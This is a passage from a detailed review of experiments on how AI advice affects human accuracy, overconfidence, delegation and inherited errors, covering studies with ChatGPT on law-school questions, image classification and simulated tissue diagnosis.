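All three losses in the middle column were statistically significant. None of the gains in the last column met the strict threshold that He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses. People who had judged their score correctly showed no significant change.

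He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led people who had underestimated themselves to overestimate themselves, or put them off the AI by exposing its errors. Both explanations are possible, especially since the AI got two of the four tutorial questions wrong, but luck could produce much the same results. People who underestimated their score on the first set had mostly done unusually well, and people who overestimated it had mostly done badly. Both groups would move back towards their normal scores on new questions, with or without a tutorial. On the second set, they scored almost the same, 55% and 51%. Luck could also explain why their estimates improved, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right.

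A comparison with people who had no tutorial avoids this problem. On the second set, the tutorial had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.12) or on any measure of reliance. He and colleagues think its benefits for some people cancelled out its harm to others. They could check this by tracking people who misjudged themselves and had no tutorial. If those people's scores moved the same way, the tutorial did not cause the changes. For now, the income experiments are better evidence that feedback improves self-judgement, because Ma and colleagues compared people who had feedback with people who did not.

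Half the participants also saw highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI's answer. These made no measurable difference to how people used its advice.

### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw only a suggested answer, sometimes with highlights. Fernandes and colleagues gave people a chatbot that could explain its answers and respond to follow-up questions. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the Fernandes study in October 2025, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the figures below come from a January 2025 version.

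In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. A ChatGPT window running GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They got 13.0 questions right on average, more than the 9.5 averaged by people who answered the same questions without AI in Jansen and colleagues' study, but slightly fewer than the 13.65 ChatGPT averaged alone over 100 attempts. On average, participants believed they had got 16.5 right.

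Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with its own comparison group, and its results do not support news coverage that presented AI as the cause of this gap. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), for example, describes AI help as improving performance while distorting people's ability to judge it. In the second experiment, the researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

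| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 people without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| 245 people with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. With or without it, they overestimated by almost four questions. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI and only five of the 250 recruited to work with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, it is a better comparison than the one with Jansen and colleagues' participants, who took part in a different study and had no bonus.

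Working with ChatGPT also did not make people think they had become better at logic. Before the first experiment, participants guessed that they would get 11.6 questions right without AI. After answering 20 questions with ChatGPT's capable help, they again guessed 11.6, which is probably too high given how others scored. Koch proposes that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with AI, but participants in this experiment seem not to have done so.

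### Did the usual pattern by skill disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished when people used ChatGPT, but the plain averages don't show this. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, a statistically significant difference. The second experiment had the same pattern, although it was weaker with ChatGPT than without.

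The claim comes from a statistical model. If a person's real chance of answering correctly is Φ(z), the model says that they will estimate it as

Φ((z + b) / σ)

Here z is the person's skill, b is how much the group overrates itself on average, and σ is how weakly people's estimates follow their skill. When σ is 1, everyone's estimate is too high by the same amount on the scale of z. When σ is above 1, estimates differ less between weak and strong performers, so weak performers overrate themselves more and strong performers less. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

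In the second experiment, σ was estimated at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with ChatGPT. Only the estimate without AI was clearly above 1.

| Real chance of a right answer | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 71% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% |

Weak performers overrate themselves by about 25 points in both columns. The main difference is among strong performers, who overrate themselves by 10 points with ChatGPT and 5 without it. So the pattern disappears on the model's scale but remains in ordinary scores. The model also uses a single σ for each group, so it can't show whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones, which was the question in the original dispute.

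ChatGPT also left participants with similar levels of skill, so there was little difference for their self-estimates to reflect. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people about equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they were doing, without removing the underlying bias.

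### People who know more about AI

Participants rated their own understanding of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. In both experiments, those who reported more technical knowledge overestimated their scores on the reasoning questions more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20), though they scored no higher. In the Aalto University release, co-author Robin Welsch says "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence."

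This claim goes further than the data. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. People also rated their own knowledge in the questionnaire, and someone who rates their knowledge generously may rate their performance generously too. People who worked without AI did not fill in the questionnaire, so they can't be used as a comparison. Generous self-rating is a weaker explanation for a result in the second experiment, where people who reported more technical knowledge were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21). In the first experiment that correlation was only −0.10, which could be chance. At the least, knowing more about how AI works did not protect people from overestimating what they had achieved with it.

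### When a bare answer raises overconfidence

In another experiment, overconfidence did increase after people saw an AI's answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People working alone were right 66% of the time and gave themselves a 70% chance of being right, so they were overconfident by only four points. Even the least overconfident of the five language models overestimated its accuracy by about 20 points.

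Other participants answered, stated their confidence and could then revise both. A control group revised without any new information, one group saw a language model's answer, and another saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but people's confidence rose more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence, though the second group was not significantly more accurate than the first.

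The changes came from people who had been unsure of their answers. Among answers given with below-median confidence, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. When people also saw the model's confidence, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points. Accuracy and overconfidence hardly changed for answers given with above-median confidence. So the people most open to advice gained the most from it, but they also ended up overestimating the most how often they were right.

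Sun and colleagues point out that this matters when people act on their confidence. Someone who is right more often but much too sure may invest too much in each decision, and can lose more by doing so than they gain from being more accurate.

### An assistant that gives wrong answers on purpose

To measure overconfidence and error mirroring together, an experimenter has to control when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. A well-known example asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

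Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those in the AI group opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. The third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. Some of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, along with immediate feedback. Their unaided accuracy is based on one randomly placed question per person, for which no chatbot was available.

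| Share of answers right | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% in the laboratory is strong evidence of error mirroring, because the experiment randomized both who had the AI and when it was wrong. These percentages include questions on which people never opened the chat. If the AI affected only the questions on which people consulted it, a wrong answer lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 points, and a right answer raised it by about 46.

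Shaw and Nave emphasise that people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that many people would have given without it. More than half of the answers in the group without AI were wrong.

Confidence did not fall when the AI led people astray. In the laboratory, people with access to the AI reported 77% confidence in their answers overall, compared with 65% for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. The online experiment measured confidence after every answer:

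| Online experiment, both groups combined | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 53% | 74% | 38% |
| Average confidence | 78% | about 82% | about 82% |
| Net confidence | +25 | about +8 | about +44 |

As with the law-school questions, people were about as overconfident with the AI as without it. Their net confidence with the AI, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about 26 points. But their overconfidence with the AI was concentrated on the questions it had got wrong, where they most needed to doubt their answers.

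A time limit did not remove the pattern. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the AI was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the AI, so they may differ from those who didn't.

Bonuses and feedback helped more. With them, people rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%. Average accuracy with the AI available also rose by about 14 points while confidence did not, so overconfidence shrank. But accuracy without the AI rose by 22 points, which suggests that people were thinking harder about every question. When the AI was wrong, people given bonuses and feedback were still 19 points less accurate than when working alone, compared with a 12-point drop for people without them. That difference could be due to chance,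 but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did better on a test of fluid intelligence, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to get the answer right anyway. These results fit that idea, but the experiments recorded people's answers, not their reasoning. A participant who had found ChatGPT reliable before might have read its explanation carefully, seen nothing wrong and accepted it. Participants had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had told it to mislead them.

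### Does fluent help hide people's errors from them?

A popular explanation for such misplaced confidence is that well-written answers remove the cues that help people notice their own mistakes. Someone solving a logic problem alone may get stuck, reread the question or hesitate between two options, all of which are imperfect warnings that their answer could be wrong. A chatbot's explanation removes most of that struggle, and because it is easy to read, the problem seems easy too. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) makes this argument and adds that novices are especially vulnerable. Dolan relates it to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

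Some evidence suggests that the style of an answer affects how much people trust it. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people became more confident in an AI's answers when its explanations were longer, but no better at telling which answers were right. This result concerns trust in the AI and doesn't show that people lost track of their own errors.

If fluent help did remove those cues, people's confidence should separate their right and wrong answers less well when they use AI. Fernandes and colleagues found no such decline, with an AUC for people's confidence of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. People were poor at this even without ChatGPT, so there was little room for a decline. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, the AUC was 0.70 for people who had worked with an AI and 0.75 for those who had not, but the study's groups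 did not differ significantly.

The timing of the law-school estimates also counts against this explanation. Before seeing any questions or AI responses, participants in the first experiment predicted that they would get 16.0 questions right with ChatGPT's help. Afterwards they estimated 16.5, but they actually got 13.0, so about 85% of the overestimate was there from the start. Smooth explanations might have stopped people from correcting their expectations, but can't have created those expectations. Sun and colleagues' participants became more overconfident after seeing an answer with no explanation.

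A simpler explanation is that people overrate the AI. After the law-school test, participants estimated that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 of the 20 questions right, about four more than it did. In response to an open-ended question, 59% described relying on it heavily. Someone who mostly copied ChatGPT and overrated it this much would expect a high score for themselves, but they would be misjudging the AI's ability more than their own.

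This could also explain why AI help increased overconfidence in one study and not in the other. When people adopt an AI's answers, their misjudgement of the AI replaces their misjudgement of themselves. On the law-school questions, people without AI already overestimated their scores by almost four out of 20, about as much as people with AI overestimated ChatGPT's score, so adopting its answers made little difference to their overconfidence. On the yes-or-no questions, people without AI were overconfident by only four percentage points, and trusting the model too much increased that. These experiments were not designed to test this idea, and Sun and colleagues do not report how accurate their participants thought the models were.

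The two explanations suggest different remedies. In the Aalto University release, Daniela da Silva Fernandes proposes that the AI ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that they discover what they haven't understood. That makes sense if fluent answers are hiding people's errors. If people mainly overrate the AI, it would be more useful to show them how often it fails on the kind of question they are asking. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving everyone the same answers from the same AI, while separately varying how polished the AI's reasoning sounds and whether people know its real accuracy. The experimenter would then measure how well people spot their own mistakes.

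## Classifying images: handing tasks over and losing distinct human knowledge

People can usually check an AI's label for a photograph by looking again, whereas checking its answer to a logic question usually requires working through the problem again. Experiments on image classification have therefore produced some of the best results for people working with AI. They have also produced some of the clearest evidence that people don't know which answers they will get wrong.

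### Combining labels that people gave alone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, avoided both obstacles by having people and neural networks label the same photographs separately, then combining their labels with a statistical model. The people never saw the AI's answers, so they couldn't copy them and didn't have to choose between those answers and their own.

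The researchers distorted photographs of 16 kinds of animal and everyday object, such as bears, boats and ovens, to make them harder to recognise. Each of the 145 participants labelled 200 pictures and rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five well-known image-recognition networks gave a probability for each of the 16 labels. The model combined any two of these sources in four steps.

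1. It assumes that each source has a score for every label on every picture. The correct label's score is higher on average, and the source's skill, d, is the size of that advantage in standard deviations.
2. It allows two sources' scores for the same label to be correlated (ρ). If a blurred shape looks like a boat to one of them, it may look like a boat to the other.
3. It reads a network's scores from the network's probabilities. A person's scores are hidden, so it infers them from the label the person chose and how confident they were.
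4. It estimates skill and correlation from pictures whose correct labels it has, and uses them to find the most probable label for each new picture.

A pair combined in this way performs like a single source with skill r, where

- two people: r² = 2·dH² / (1 + ρ)
- a person and a network: r² = (dH² + dM² − 2ρ·dH·dM) / (1 − ρ²)

The formula for two networks is the same as for two people, with dM in place of dH. Accuracy rises with r. With L labels to choose from, accuracy is the chance that the correct label's score is higher than all the others, or ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution below x.

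The lower the correlation, the more a second source adds. On mildly distorted pictures, two people's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 and two networks' scores 0.65 to 0.75, but a person's and a network's had a correlation of only about 0.4. (These correlations describe hidden scores, so they are not comparable with the error correlations given earlier for right and wrong answers.) For their general predictions, Steyvers and colleagues used 0.62, 0.71 and 0.33. If every person and every network would get 80% right alone, the formulas then give these results:

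| Who labels the pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person or one network | 80% |
| Two networks | 85% |
| Two people | 86% |
| A person and a network | 91% |

### How large the accuracy gap can be

Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test for complementarity than beating the better of the two alone. The person and the network together had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Whether they can do so depends on how far apart they are in accuracy and how strongly their scores are correlated. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the formulas allow the following range:

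| Correlation between person and network | Network accuracy at which the mixed pair is best |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 63% to 96% |
| 0 | 35% to almost 100% |

Below the range, a second person would be more useful than the network, and above it, a second network would be more useful than the person. The data broadly fit the theory across 320 comparisons covering different networks, amounts of extra training and levels of distortion. AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always help a person as much as another person would have.

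The limits apply only to this stricter test. Rearranging the formula for a person and a network gives

r² = dH² + (dM − ρ·dH)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term can't be negative, so an ideal combination is never worse than the person alone or, by the same argument, the network alone. The term is zero only when the weaker source's skill is exactly ρ times the stronger one's. A network that is much less accurate than a person can therefore still help, if the method for combining their answers uses good estimates of skill and correlation. People who make the final decision have to guess those quantities, which helps to explain why the average pair in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did worse than its better member.

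Even a crude confidence rating improved the combination. On the most distorted pictures, combining labels alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both sources' confidence and correcting for each source's habits (such as labelling too many things as birds) raised accuracy to 74.8%. Leaving out people's confidence lowered this to 73.8%, and leaving out the networks' confidence lowered it to 70.1%. The networks had an advantage because they gave a probability for every label, while people rated only the label they chose.

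Higher accuracy does not by itself make a network's errors resemble human ones, so people may still help networks that are more accurate than these older ones. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found consistent differences between human and AI errors even when the AI was more accurate overall. A simple rule for combining people and AI beat people alone, AI alone and pairs of AI systems.

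### Who should hand pictures over

Combining answers requires the person to label every picture. Delegation saves some of that work because whoever looks at a picture first can label it or pass it to the other. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people who could pass pictures to an AI with an AI that could pass pictures to people. The final version, with more experiments, appeared in *Information Systems Research* in 2022.

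The task was to label 100 photographs, choosing for each from ten options illustrated with example pictures. The AI was a Google image classifier that got 77 of the 100 right. In the first experiment, 154 people could press a button to pass the current picture to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was, but they didn't see its answer before or after deciding. They earned five cents for each correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

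The AI passed a picture to a person whenever its confidence in its best label was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The researchers applied this rule after the experiment, using the answers of 146 people who had labelled all 100 pictures without knowing about the rule.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People pass pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
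| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI passes pictures to people | 87.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 89.9% |

The button made no statistically significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.12), and people who had it still did worse than the AI alone. But when the AI passed pictures to people, the pair came within three points of the ceiling. Only three of the 146 people would have made the AI's results worse.

Handing over pictures could have led to the same accuracy whether the AI passed them to people or people passed them to the AI. The 89.9% ceiling implies that people were right on about 13 of the 23 pictures that the AI got wrong, while the AI was right on about 18 of the 28 that people got wrong. Someone who knew which pictures they would get wrong could also have reached 89.9% by passing those to the AI.

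One limitation of the AI-led result is that everyone labelled the full mixture of easy and hard pictures, whereas in a real workplace people would see only those the AI was unsure about. They might concentrate more on these pictures or get tired of them, and the experiment couldn't show which.

The AI's rule also depends on its confidence being informative, which is less certain when pictures differ from its training data. To test this, Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of all 100 pictures. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right and people with the button got 51%. The AI still improved by about nine percentage points when it handed people the pictures on which its confidence was below 50%, and the pair was more accurate than either the AI or people alone at every threshold below 95%.

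### Why people passed on the wrong pictures

The pattern of people's choices suggests that they did badly because they didn't know which pictures they would get wrong, rather than because they disliked relying on an AI or had no sensible strategy. Among the 59 easier pictures, each of which at least 70% of people working alone had labelled correctly, participants handed the harder ones to the AI more often. They handed over the other 41 about 18% of the time, regardless of difficulty.

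In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about every picture from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as they liked. Another was advised to delegate unless their certainty was 4. For a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

| Group | Pictures passed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised to use the rule | 34.2% | 76.7% |
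| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who heard the rule delegated more than twice as often, and people in all three groups handed over the pictures they felt least sure about. This makes dislike of the AI an unlikely explanation. But neither version of the rule led to results significantly better than the AI's 77%. On the harder pictures, how sure people felt on average was almost unrelated to how many of them labeled the picture correctly (R² = 0.01, compared with 0.65 on the easier ones).

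Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what they know. Their data support this but also show that people had some sense of when they might be wrong. Participants who were free to choose which pictures to hand over were right on 43% of the pictures they kept with a certainty of 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. A good rule for deciding which pictures to hand over could have used these ratings.

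The rule they received was poor for that purpose because it compared a person's certainty on one picture with the AI's accuracy on all pictures. If the group with the automatic rule was also right on 87% of the pictures it kept, its overall accuracy of 77.5% implies that the AI was right on only about 59% of the pictures it received. This estimate is rough because people in this group seem to have overstated their certainty to avoid automatic delegation, but it suggests that pictures people found hard were often hard for the AI too. Following the rule meant giving up answers held with a certainty of 3, some of which were probably more reliable than the AI's.

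A better rule would compare the person's confidence with the AI's on each picture, as Steyvers and colleagues' model does. So the experiment shows that people can't delegate well using their own certainty and the AI's average accuracy, but not that their certainty is useless.

Feedback did not improve delegation either. In a third experiment, 141 people saw the correct label and the AI's label after each picture, and 148 did not. The two groups delegated about equally often (12.4% and 12.0%) and were about equally accurate (54.4% and 53.4%). But these participants were far less accurate than those in the earlier experiments, and half of them delegated at most 1% of the pictures. Many may have paid little attention to the task, so the result is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't help.

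### Better individuals, weaker groups

People who get advice from an AI see its answer and may copy its mistakes, while people who delegate a task to it don't see the answer. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied how advice affects "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that the AI does not. For questions with one right answer, this knowledge corresponds to the opportunity.

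In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced their unique knowledge, because people's answers became more alike. The researchers then used the data to simulate groups that pooled their answers. Groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it, although each member was more accurate.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose 11 people answer yes-or-no questions and the majority decides. Each person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 77% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Now suppose everyone sees the AI's answers and each person adopts them on a random half of the questions.

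| | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person's accuracy | 70% | 73.5% |
| Person right and AI wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Majority's accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Majority's accuracy when the AI is wrong | 92% | 15% |

A majority vote cancels out most mistakes when people work without advice, because different people make different mistakes. But those who copy the AI all make the same mistakes. When the AI's advice is wrong, each person is right only 35% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong too.

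The example exaggerates how well real groups do without advice, because people share many errors even when they work alone. Two people's scores on distorted pictures had a correlation of 0.7, so they were far from independent. The loss matters only when someone pools several people's judgements. A patient who sees one doctor benefits if that doctor becomes more accurate, but a second opinion is less useful if both doctors have used the same AI.

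Fügener and colleagues propose personalising the AI's advice so that it doesn't push everyone towards the same answers. In their tests, this worked well for individuals and for groups. Another solution would be to collect everyone's answer before showing the AI's, but people would then lose the time they might save by using the AI from the start.

### When people used an AI almost perfectly

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found that people came close to the oracle ceiling, whereas some other experiments on labelling pictures found that people use AI badly. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Bayesian model, and they used the same 16 categories and kind of distortion. This time, though, people saw the AI's suggestions and made the final decision.

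The 132 participants each labelled 256 pictures, with the AI's help on 192 of them. The AI was less accurate than people for a third of the participants, about as accurate for another third, and more accurate for the rest. The screen showed all 16 categories and shaded those the AI rated as likely in green, with a darker shade for higher confidence. Participants saw the correct label after every picture.

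All three versions of the AI made people more accurate. People who used the weakest version were also more accurate than the AI alone, so they must have rejected many of its mistakes. People who used the other two versions had accuracy closer to the AI's own. The highest accuracy they could have reached can't have been far above the AI's, so they needed less skill in choosing when to rely on the AI to get close to that maximum.

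Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also conclude that people showed no automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. They base this on comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy of always following the AI. That comparison rules out blind copying, but people could still have mirrored some of the AI's errors. The study's design would allow a direct test of this on the pictures the AI got wrong, because everyone labelled the same pictures and the computer varied which ones came with help.

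They suggest three reasons for the good results. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, rating their confidence made them think about how sure they were, and feedback taught them when to trust the AI. Each is plausible, but none seems to be enough alone. Participants in the delegation experiments also looked at photographs of objects and animals, and they still delegated badly, even though one of the experiments asked for certainty ratings and another gave feedback after every picture.

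A more important difference may be that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed people the AI's label and its confidence for each picture. Someone deciding whether to delegate has to predict who will be right, while someone who sees a distorted shape and the suggestion "bear" can check whether the shape could be a bear. The suggestion might even help them recognise an animal they couldn't make out before, which would improve their accuracy even if they didn't know their own limits.

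The categories probably mattered too. Anyone can tell a bear from an oven once they make out the shape, but the delegation experiments drew on 1,000 categories that include dog breeds, which people can confuse even when they see the dog clearly. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same pictures and the same AI and varying only whether they see its label before deciding to rely on it.

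The result also fits the moving-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, which used the same kind of feedback and confidence display. It does not easily apply to tasks where wrong advice looks as convincing as right advice, such as Shaw and Nave's questions with tempting wrong answers.

### Advice from machines with unfamiliar faults

Steyvers and colleagues recommend that an AI adviser be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible. But independence helps only if people accept the AI's corrections. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi tested whether people respond differently to an AI that makes the same mistakes as they do.

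The researchers first asked 305 people to make predictions without help. Some judged from photographs whether a person was over 21. Others predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. The researchers then used these answers to build artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different errors. One type erred on the cases people found hardest, another on the cases people found easiest, and a third at random.

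Another 596 people then made 50 predictions each. They answered, saw an adviser's prediction and could change their answer. They received feedback on the first 25 cases, so they could learn what kind of mistakes their adviser made.

| Adviser's errors | First answer differed from the advice | Switched after disagreeing | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
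| Like people's | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Unlike people's | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

People were much more willing to accept a correction from an adviser that made humanlike errors. They also rated it as more useful, predictable and accurate, although it was no more accurate than the other two. Mistakes on easy cases may have made the other advisers look incompetent.

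Yet people changed more answers overall with the adviser whose errors differed from theirs, because it disagreed with them more than twice as often. Their accuracy also rose slightly more with this adviser, although the difference was only just statistically significant. But they made worse use of its advice relative to the oracle ceiling, because the ceiling was higher and they rejected much of the good advice.

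The last two columns, which come from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' statistical model, show that people accepted right advice about 1.4 times as often as wrong advice from the humanlike adviser, and about three times as often from the unlike adviser. These estimates suggest that an adviser's mistakes are easier to catch when they fall on easy cases, although the researchers report no evidence that the similarity of errors affects how well people tell good advice from bad. The researchers also created unusually extreme versions of both advisers, and a real AI would probably fall between them.

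An AI that makes different errors from people is clearly better when a computer combines their answers, but this advantage can shrink when people make the final decision. How much it shrinks may depend on how easily people can verify the AI's corrections. Hemmer and colleagues found a large benefit from an AI trained on pictures that people find hard, but those corrections were easy to check. Looking again at a defendant's profile, by contrast, doesn't show whether the person will reoffend.

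### Delegating to an AI in a quiz

People may delegate better when they can base the decision on an AI's record instead of predicting their own errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* tested this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team had up to three people and two AI partners. In one part of the game, both people and AI partners could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team could lose points for a wrong answer. Teams could stop an AI partner from answering for the rest of the game.

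Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AI partners than the researchers estimated they would have by leaving them active. Together these teams gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed. But only 9% of their decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. The estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if an AI had not interrupted first.

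This kind of delegation differs from handing over single pictures. The players had to judge from an AI's earlier answers whether it was reliable enough to keep playing. They didn't have to predict which questions they would get wrong themselves.

In another part of the game, teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from both AI partners, and then gave a final answer.

| | Share of answers right |
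|---|---|
| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of its AI partners, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI partners | 77.6% |
| The team or at least one AI partner | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams easily achieved complementarity and scored slightly above the oracle ceiling. They could exceed the ceiling because discussion sometimes led them to an answer that neither they nor the AI partners had given at first. They also kept 98% of their correct first answers. When the two AI partners disagreed, teams got better over the rounds at choosing the one that was right.

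The conditions favoured collaboration. The players were skilled and motivated, and the question writers had deliberately mixed clues that are hard for people with clues that are hard for AI. Teams could also see whether their two AI partners agreed, which isn't possible with a single adviser. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when they disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right.

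Agreement misled teams when an AI partner shared their mistake. If a team's first answer was wrong and one AI partner agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI partner's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Players treated agreement as independent confirmation, much as the radiologists did when they and the AI had seen the same shadow on an X-ray.

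## Classifying tissue samples: errors that people keep after the AI is gone

People who copy an AI's mistakes might stop once the AI is gone, or they might keep making them when they work alone. The second would be worse, because an organisation could no longer use people's unaided answers to check the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether the mistakes persist, using a medical diagnosis task so simple that people rarely got it wrong by themselves.

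### A diagnosis that people can make alone

Vicente and Matute invented a disease, Lindsay syndrome, and asked people to detect it in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the reverse. The share of dark cells was 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20%, so people could see the right answer for every sample. Participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

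In the first two experiments, the main task had 60 samples, ten of each kind. One group saw the label "positive" or "negative" above each sample and believed that an AI had produced it, but the experimenters had chosen the labels themselves. The labels were right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells. The experimenters put none of these ten among the first ten samples, so that people would not lose trust in the AI at the start. A control group classified the same pictures without labels.

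In the second and third experiments, people who had used the AI later worked without it. This stage included five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer.

In the second experiment, people working alone were right about 99% of the time and the AI 83% of the time. People who saw the AI's labels were right 94% of the time, so they would have done better to ignore them.

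### The same mistakes, with and without the AI

In the third experiment, everyone worked with the AI in one stage and without it in the other, and the order varied. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, then repeated the two-stage task with first- and third-year medical students to see whether trainees would learn an AI's mistakes while working with it. The table shows how often people misclassified the misleading samples.

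| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI | Without having used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 169 psychology students | 22% | Not tested | 7% |
| 2023, 199 people online | 35% | 18% | 5% to 6% |
| 2023, 197 people online | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2025, 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

In the three experiments that later tested people without the AI, 45% to 87% of the extra errors remained. The AI also affected how people labelled the ambiguous samples. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI gave 58% of these samples the label it had wrongly given to the 40% samples, compared with 43% in the control group. The figures were 74% and 53% in the third experiment, and 76% and 39% among the medical students.

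Samples with 40% dark cells are harder than most, but their difficulty doesn't explain the errors, because the control group saw the same pictures and rarely got them wrong. People with the AI also made almost no errors on samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split but which the AI labelled correctly. Chance decided who saw the AI's labels, so the labels must have caused the difference between the groups, which makes this an unusually clear case of error mirroring.

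People differed widely. In the second experiment, the average error rate was 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to follow each wrong label, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. Some people must have followed nearly all the wrong labels, while many others followed few or none.

The medical students who had used the AI also made slightly fewer errors on the other samples, both while using it and afterwards. Vicente and colleagues take this to mean that people can learn good habits from an AI as well as bad ones. But the difference was only one or two percentage points, and their statistical test seems to treat each answer as if it came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

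### Habit, trust or a new rule

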